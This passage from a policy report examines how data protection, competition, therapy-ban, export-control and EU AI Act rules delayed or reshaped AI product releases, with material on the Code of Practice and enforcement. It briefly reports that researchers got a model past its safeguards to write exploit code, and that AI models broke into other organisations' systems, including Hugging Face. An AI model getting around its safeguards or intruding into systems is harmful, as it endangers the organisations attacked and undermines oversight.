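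The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but this is weak evidence that it won't. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they overlap with only ten months of the data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that, given the GDPR cases, policymakers should weigh the risk of delays when they design AI rules.

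The figures on causes are less certain than the figures on dates, because companies rarely publish the reasoning behind a launch, and one that has fallen behind schedule may prefer to blame a regulator. Still, regulation would remain the main cause of most delays unless the researchers had misjudged at least 22 of the 56 cases they attributed to it. The cases also aren't independent, since a company can withhold several models in one decision.

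The count covers four large American companies, so it also omits start-ups that never launched in Europe, and it leaves out phone features that aren't language models. Because the study measures differences between markets, it can't detect a company that changed or postponed a model everywhere to satisfy the EU. Such a model would have arrived on the same day in all three places. The study therefore doesn't measure how often one market's standard spreads to the others.

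### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data on a huge scale to train its models, had not told people about it, and did nothing to keep children under 13 off ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the GDPR, but it switched ChatGPT off for everyone in Italy.

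In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after the shutdown. It explained more fully how it used personal data and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also set up a form that let users across Europe object to the use of their data for training, although only Italy had ordered changes.

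Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian order hastened this change, but companies worried about trade secrets wanted the same control, so the order may not have been the main reason.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal, and that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of around €750,000. On those figures, leaving Italy would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. But the GDPR applies in every EU country, and other European regulators had begun to look into ChatGPT. OpenAI stood to lose the whole EU market, which gave the Garante far more leverage than Italian revenue alone would have.

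In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot collected. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. A company with little other business in the EU risks little by ignoring regulators there, but a licensed insurer does not have that option.

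### Meta's image-reading models

Training data was also the underlying reason for Meta's absence. In June 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, at the request of Ireland's regulator. A month later it said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to release the model in the UK, which has nearly the same data protection law.

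Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, so it could not simply block European internet addresses. Instead, when it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for the image-reading models gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or to companies based there. Europeans could still use the text-only models, as well as finished products that contained the image-reading ones. European software developers lost the most from this response to the GDPR, a law that protects individuals' data. A German company could not lawfully build an app on the image-reading models, but an American company could build the same app and sell it to Germans.

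Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), and kept its exclusion of European developers from models that can read images. Both models released that day could read images, so European developers had no access to the whole new generation. The stated obstacle shrank soon afterwards, when Ireland's regulator reviewed Meta's revised plan for training on public posts and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Meta began the training in late May 2025.

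Uncertainty about the rules explains the first exclusion better than the second, because OpenAI and Google were already offering Europeans models that could read images, under the same law. Meta's position differed from theirs because it wanted to train on its users' posts and gave its models away for others to alter. But Meta was also campaigning publicly against EU rules, and it later refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. A company opposing rules gains something by visibly staying out of a market, as the life insurers that left Texas hoped to. The public record does not show whether Meta acted from that motive or from caution.

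### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute with the EU concerns competition law rather than training data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which also delayed Meta's Threads, requires the largest technology platforms, called gatekeepers, to let rivals' products work with theirs. In June 2024 Apple said the law would keep three new features off European devices that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025. The five-month gap can't all be attributed to the DMA, because the update that brought the tools to Europe also added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish.

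The second delay has no such rival explanation. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple gave its reasons in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), writing that as soon as it offered Siri AI in the EU, it would have to let any rival assistant read and send a user's messages, make purchases and act inside other apps. It argued that hackers could hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos.

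Apple had proposed to the regulators an intermediary program for devices in the EU, through which rival assistants could reach the same functions as Siri AI more safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account of the same talks. He said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had asked for an exemption instead of developing a solution that met EU standards, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same proposal. A plan to launch first and open up over 18 months would have given Apple an advantage over rival assistants during that time, and a regulator could fairly call that a temporary exemption.

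Apple's choice of devices is better evidence than either side's statement. *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (9to5Mac, 2026) explains that Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, which are not subject to the same gatekeeper requirements. The company, the customers and the privacy law are the same on a Mac as on an iPhone, so the DMA must account for most of the difference. European Apple Watch owners also lose Siri AI, although the decision isn't aimed at the watch, because it needs a paired iPhone that has the feature.

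This comparison shows that the rule caused the delay, but not that the rule demanded as much as Apple claimed or that no safe way of complying existed. Google faces the same law with its Android phones. MacRumors (2026) reported that in July 2026 an EU official said Google's changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how the company could comply and avoid heavy fines. Apple had not reached that stage. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Siri AI was still blocked on European iPhones at the end of a 30 June video call between Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Apple has said it hopes to bring the feature to the EU eventually, but has not given a date.

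### AI therapy apps after the Illinois ban

Unlike the rules that Meta and Apple faced, a ban cannot be met by spending more on compliance. On 1 August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that bars anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions (IDFPR, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). IDFPR, the state department that licenses therapists, can impose fines of up to $10,000. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., said the law was meant to ensure that only licensed therapists provide therapy.

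Slingshot AI, a start-up, withdrew its chatbot Ash from Illinois after the state barred AI from acting as a therapist. Within days people there could not set up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), and a pop-up told them that the state was still working out its policy. By October Slingshot was using the message to ask users to email their legislators and to complain of "misguided legislation", Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*. The life insurers that left Texas in 1907 lobbied through their trade association, whereas an app can ask its lost customers directly, at no cost, to lobby for it.

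The chatbot company Earkick stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the state's law "very muddy". In late September 2025 the company changed the description on its website from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", possibly without changing the product. Earkick has one website, so people in every state saw the new wording. A small part of the Illinois rule may have spread this way because keeping one description was easier than keeping two. The reason for the change is uncertain, because Nevada had passed a similar ban and federal regulators had just opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies.

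Both responses depended on which products the Illinois law covered. The law does not ban wellness apps such as Calm, a meditation guide, and many of the new state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support. Slingshot AI had marketed Ash as the first AI designed for therapy, which brought it under the Illinois ban. In slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration, the company calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress.

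When insurers left Texas, customers could buy a similar policy from another company that the state also regulated, whereas someone in Illinois who loses Ash can turn to a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy. Slingshot, which has an obvious interest in this argument, made it in Ash's pop-up, but the gap in the law is real. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist whose team at Dartmouth ran a controlled trial of its own therapy chatbot, pointed out to Shastri that Illinois offers no way to submit evidence that an app is safe and effective. Slingshot has since released a study of 300 users, conducted with academic researchers, to support its safety claims (ClearHealthCosts, 2026), though under the Illinois law such a study can't win it permission to return. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the bills in Illinois and Nevada, answered the general complaint by saying that a shortage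 of therapists does not justify giving people with serious illnesses a bot.

More states acted in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that Maine's law, in effect since 29 July, treats the sale of AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, and that a similar Rhode Island law starts on 1 January 2027. Tennessee instead prohibits AI systems that advertise themselves as qualified mental health professionals. A company can satisfy Tennessee's rule by changing what it says about its product, as Earkick did, but in Maine it may have to change the product or leave. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) found that at least six states had taken four different approaches by the end of July.

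An app that leaves Illinois gives up about 4 percent of the US population. If a dozen states passed the same ban, leaving them all could cost more than redesigning the app around a human therapist. The company might then offer the redesigned app nationwide, as carmakers did with cars built to California's emissions standards. This is less likely while six states take four different approaches, because a redesign that satisfies one state may not satisfy the next.

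### The order that came from Washington

The most abrupt withdrawal of 2026 did not involve a strict foreign market. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

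On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, which restricts what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as used by hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

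The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones, including one from OpenAI and a Chinese model, found the same flaws. The company called the finding too minor to justify recalling a commercial product, but complied while it negotiated.

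On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of the company's computing power for testing and research.

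Although the order did not mention Americans, it worked like a company-wide rule. Anthropic can block a country by its internet addresses, but it could not sort people inside the United States by citizenship within hours. The cost of a separate version (D in the payoff model) was too high, so a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. The remedy, a new filter, also applies to users everywhere, and it rejects more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

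Anthropic could not respond by leaving either. Like Home Life in New York, it faced a rule made by its home government. A company can decline the terms that a strict host such as the EU sets for its own market, but its home government can reach its sales in every market. Anthropic also had federal contracts to protect and was preparing to go public, Bove noted, which gave Washington further leverage.

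The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July about the security of Mythos. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic’s EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk* argues that the larger issue was Europe's dependence on models that a foreign government can switch off. Captain Compliance sells compliance services and benefits from such worries, but GovAI similarly wrote that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That was the case for publicly released models in the first half of 2026. The EU's rules delayed none of the four companies' models between January and May, and in June an American order removed one that Europeans already had.

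### Withholding a product and leaving a market

The table puts the main episodes in order of date.

| Product and place | Rule | What the company did | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order under the GDPR | Switched it off, then returned with changes | Four weeks in 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus on the web, EU | Not stated | Released it late | 71 days in 2024 |
| Llama models that read images, EU | Data protection, by Meta's account | Excluded Europeans by licence | From September 2024, with no end date announced |
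| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | DMA | Released it late | Five months, to March 2025 |
| Ash, Illinois | Ban on AI therapy | Blocked new users | From August 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones, EU | DMA | Withheld it | Announced June 2026, with no end date |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide | US export control | Switched it off, then returned with a new filter | 19 days in 2026 |

None of the companies in GovAI's data left the EU or the UK. Meta, which withheld the most models, kept running Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in both. Among large developers, OpenAI came closest to leaving a jurisdiction when it withdrew from Italy for four weeks, and it returned after accepting most of the regulator's terms. Ash's withdrawal from Illinois, which had banned what the company sold, is the only clear case of a company leaving a jurisdiction over an AI rule.

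Large companies prefer withholding because the rules allow them to drop one product and keep selling the others. Suppose Siri AI would add $200 million to Apple's profit in the EU, and opening the iPhone to rival assistants would cost it $300 million. Apple would lose $100 million by launching and nothing by waiting, and it would still sell iPhones there in either case. New Jersey tied all of an insurer's licences together. Under a similar rule, Apple would lose its entire EU business by withholding Siri AI, so it would launch. No AI law ties a company's products together in this way. The DMA, as Apple reads it, has the opposite effect, because Apple must open the iPhone to rival assistants only once it launches its own.

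This makes the threat to withhold a product more credible than the threat to leave, but also weaker. Europeans who can't use Siri AI can still use other assistants, and most will not change their vote over it. By contrast, an insurer that stops writing home policies can hold up the sale of a house.

A count of exits understates the harm from strict rules. Every large AI company stayed in the EU, but about 41 models came late or not at all. Most of the harm fell on people who wanted the newest product in its first months. For Meta's licences, which had no end date, it fell on businesses that had to build on something else.

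Small companies probably leave more often than this record suggests. Small home insurers left states more often than large ones, and the AI data cover four of the world's richest developers. Slingshot had only one app, so withholding it in Illinois meant leaving the state. Few people outside Illinois would have noticed if the pop-up had not told users whom to email.

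## Whether the EU AI Act has become a worldwide standard

Data protection and competition law explain most of the cases in which AI products reached Europe late or not at all. The AI Act may instead have led developers to change their models everywhere, which would not show up in a comparison of release dates. Some EU policymakers wanted this outcome, known as the Brussels effect, and cited it as a reason to pass the Act quickly while they were still negotiating the text, Alex Engler wrote in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

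### What researchers forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that companies would apply parts of the Act worldwide. The forecast focused on systems the Act calls high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were most likely to sell one version everywhere for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and certain legal software. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

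Their main reason was the cost of keeping two versions (D in the payoff model), since a company may have to split a project early and maintain two sets of software. They also thought buyers elsewhere might treat EU compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product, which would lower L, the cost of selling the strict version in other markets. They expected the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be among those that spread.

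Engler expected a more limited effect. Manufacturers would probably follow the Act's product rules everywhere, because a factory saves money by making one version of a robotic arm or a medical scanner. But the EU would not set the technical standards behind those rules alone, because foreign companies and governments would help write them through international standards bodies with close ties to the European ones.

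Engler thought the result for AI in services such as hiring would depend on how a system is built. LinkedIn is a single network without national borders, so it would struggle to change its job recommendations for Europeans alone. A contractor that builds CV-screening models for separate employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it could follow the Act only for the European ones. It might keep automatic logs everywhere, since they cost little once the software exists, but it would have no reason to pay for human oversight where no law required it.

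The two forecasts reach different conclusions, but both depend on how easily a company can separate its European business from the rest. Nobody can test them on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. But the rules on transparency and on general-purpose models already apply.

### A chatbot notice and a model's risk assessment

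Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the EU have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Showing a notice to everyone costs little, and showing it only to Europeans costs only slightly more, so L and D are both close to zero and the payoff model gives no clear prediction. Engler expected websites to show the notice worldwide, because companies would not build a separate European chatbot to avoid one line of text. Phone apps often already have a version for each country, so the notice might appear only in the European ones. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that notices would spread, partly because people might regard removing one as dishonest.

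A second transparency rule is harder to confine to Europe. Developers must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate. They add the marks during generation, before anyone knows where the output will go. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it could apply to a picture generated in Texas and printed in a Madrid newspaper.

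More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses content credentials and a hidden watermark called SynthID, and has extended its marking to audio. But OpenAI was already attaching content credentials to its images in 2024, so the EU's rule can't be its only reason for marking content.

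The risk assessment of a general-purpose model is the hardest duty to divide. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The same model answers users in Dublin and Denver, so if tests show that it can write working attack code, that finding holds in both cities. A developer that wanted to test only its European model would have to train a second one, so D is very large, while L is close to zero because one assessment covers everyone.

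A developer can more easily vary what it does about a risk from region to region. It could filter answers more strictly for European users, or release the model later in the EU. An EU rule that requires developers to test their models will therefore usually affect every user, while a rule about safeguards may affect only Europeans.

### What 2,973 companies disclosed

The widest evidence on whether companies outside the EU have taken up the Act comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, 53 percent of those cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based".

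The number of companies is small. Thirteen percent of 2,973 is about 386 companies, of which about 205 cite the Act and about 96, or 3 percent of the sample, have headquarters outside the EU. About 34 of the 96 are American. Nearly 40 percent of the 96 are information technology companies, and about a quarter are based in European countries outside the EU, mostly the UK, Switzerland and Norway.

The Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever it is based, and to a foreign company whose system's output people use there. An American firm that scores job applicants for a French employer has to comply. Hajdari describes the 96 companies as having "no legal obligation" to follow the Act, but many of them probably do business in the EU and are citing a law that binds them. There would be a de facto Brussels effect only if they also followed the Act in places where it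 doesn't bind them.

Companies that cite the Act do not necessarily follow it. The Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but only 12.4 percent of the 2,973 companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to implement it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

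Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies on board oversight and on openness about their data. This may only be because a foreign company has to be large and well advised before it mentions the Act. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* welcomed the data as a sign that the EU still sets standards, but acknowledged that some American firms had responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. The Foundation's figures can't show whether the 96 companies are applying EU standards everywhere or only in Europe, since they don't compare a company's conduct in Europe with its conduct elsewhere.

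### Who signed the Code of Practice

The evidence is better for general-purpose models, because the EU asked each developer to commit publicly to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of such models, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced ones.

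Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies, because only formal technical standards can do that, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

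According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI Code. The Commission's list names 21 that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi wrote that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence against this, since the company kept selling in Europe, although it had to expect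 closer supervision.

### Whether signatories apply the Code everywhere

The safety chapter mostly governs how a company organises itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of one part of the chapter, a signatory must decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who monitors it, and who gives assurance that the system works. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". A company can't sensibly have a healthy risk culture for its European users alone, so a signatory that keeps this promise will apply it to the whole business.

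The EU AI Act's preamble says that a developer selling a model in the EU should respect EU copyright law wherever it trained the model. Otherwise, a developer could train in a country with laxer rules and sell the model in Europe. Like New York's Appleton rule for insurers, this duty makes entry to one market depend on what a company does elsewhere.

It is much harder to show that the Code changed what the leading developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities by the middle of 2024, a year before the Code existed. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the Code. That account does not establish that the Code changed OpenAI's practices, because a company can match existing practices to a new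 rule without changing them. According to the Commission's study, the Code's measures on responsibility also reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, so developers could have taken them from sources other than the EU.

The Code may still matter for companies that would like to drop their frameworks. OpenAI could have dropped a voluntary framework without breaking any promise to a regulator, but a signatory that does so has to explain itself to the Commission. The Code may have changed more for developers that had no framework before 2025, such as some of the smaller signatories.

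A rival set of commitments makes the Code's influence even harder to isolate. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It has four points and concentrates on independent audits and strong internal controls. Meta had refused the EU's Code but signed this text, which is not backed by fines. If these companies tighten their controls in 2027, either agreement could be the reason.

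### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, even if it earned little of that turnover in Europe.

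On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*).

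In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets these requests as the end of a cooperative period. Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the AI Office. In Mätzler's reading, the office now assumes that developers have prepared their documents, appointed a European representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way.

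Several incidents in which AI models hacked into other organisations' systems made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post, according to Gao. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, several campaign groups and researchers urged the Commission to go on to model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk 2026).

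The AI Office may find it hard to check those declarations. Before its new powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the office more time to impose fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for doing so, up to a limit of ten years.

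By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines or any orders to withdraw a model, so a developer deciding how carefully to comply still has to guess what the penalty for a breach would be.

### Models that a company keeps out of the EU

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that AI companies must prove their services are safe before operating in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. But a developer can launch a general-purpose model in the EU without the AI Office's approval, whereas an insurer needs a licence to operate.

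Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, so staying out of the EU market may not end a developer's duties. Those duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, and the Act's preamble says this includes building the model into a product sold there. The preamble exempts a model used only internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service the company offers others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU.

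A company that withholds its strongest model but uses it to run part of a service it sells in Germany could not easily claim the exemption, because the service depends on the model. The Hugging Face break-in bears on the exemption's other condition. According to OpenAI's own report, which Andrš quotes, a research model that OpenAI had never released played the largest confirmed role. If such an attack exposed Europeans' data, it would affect their rights even though no European had ever used the model.

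Meta's licences let Europeans use finished products built on the image-reading Llama models. An American company that sells such a product in Germany has to follow the Act's rules on AI systems, but it is less clear whether Meta would also owe duties for the underlying model.

In the payoff model, a company that leaves the EU market earns nothing there and owes nothing. If its duties continue after it leaves, withholding an AI model saves it less than the payoff model assumes, so it has more reason to comply. This affects only companies with something to lose in Europe.

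### The digital omnibus

The EU weakened its AI rules in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments approved it in June. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

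| Rule | Original date | Date under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
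| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |

Hajdari and some other press accounts give August 2026 for the high-risk duties, which was correct only until the amendment.

The new dates also determine which products are exempt. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment company that launches its software in November 2027 could sell the same version for years, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must comply immediately. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, although few AI products stay the same for long. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

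Other changes are permanent. Companies still have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Machinery that contains AI will follow the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must extend to cover AI risks. Some medium-sized companies now also get the lighter duties that the Act had reserved for small ones.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

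The lawmakers blamed missing technical standards and slow national governments, and the record supports them. Standards specify how a company can meet a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact points for enforcement, which were due the previous August, Gao reported.

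But missing standards can explain only the delay, not why the EU also relaxed the duty to train staff and gave medium-sized companies lighter treatment. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) points to the language of simplification and competitiveness around the law. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. The law's preamble lists competitiveness among its aims, so cutting costs for European business was clearly one of the motives.

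The evidence that American pressure or threats of exit influenced the EU is weaker. Washington had attacked the Code for general-purpose models, and most of the leading developers of those models are American, so if either kind of pressure had been decisive, the duties on those models would have been the obvious ones to postpone. Instead, the EU began enforcing them on schedule and postponed the duties that fall heavily on European manufacturers, employers and banks. The closest the preamble comes to expressing concern about withdrawal is where it gives developers four more months to mark AI-generated content "without disrupting the market".

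American objections may still have had effects that nobody outside the Commission can see, such as on how hard it pursues its investigations. Companies may also have warned officials privately that they would hold back high-risk products. But no company had yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so none had left the EU market over them. In New Jersey and California, by contrast, insurers had stopped selling policies before the states made concessions.

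### The Act's pull after the delay

The delay suspends most of the effect that Siegmann and Anderljung forecast. A company that doesn't have to build a compliant hiring system until December 2027 has no compliant version to sell in other countries before then.

The delay also gives companies a reason to doubt the new dates. Suppose complying would cost a company $30 million if it started now, and the company sees a one-in-four chance that the EU will drop the duty. If it waits, it has a three-in-four chance of having to spend the $30 million plus the added cost of rushing. Waiting is cheaper on average unless rushing adds more than $10 million. A company that prepared for August 2026 has already learned that it could have waited, though its early work will count if the rules take effect.

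The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models still give developers a reason to follow them worldwide, because training a second model is expensive. That incentive does not depend on the Act's timetable, but lax enforcement could weaken it.

Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that EU officials renewed their push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Virkkunen is raising it in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A pact could bind developers that the Brussels effect can't reach because they sell nothing in Europe.

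### Similar laws in other countries

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States. So far, the most similar laws have come from South Korea and Vietnam. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by level of risk. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

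These governments borrowed the EU's way of sorting AI by risk more than its penalties. South Korea's largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a multinational, while the EU can fine companies a percentage of their worldwide turnover. South Korean legislators had also been working on AI bills for several years before the EU passed its Act, so some of the resemblance may come from similar worries rather than copying. Because the omnibus delayed the EU's duties on high-risk systems, South Korea's duties on high-impact AI took effect almost two years ahead of them, although the South Korean government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

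## California, New York and Colorado as rule-setters for AI in the United States

Governments outside Europe have borrowed parts of the EU's AI Act, but the US states that regulate the most powerful models have mostly copied California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first of these state laws, on 29 September 2025. New York then rewrote its own law to match, and Illinois built on both. Colorado had earlier passed a broader law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, but abandoned it before any company had to comply.

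### What SB 53 requires

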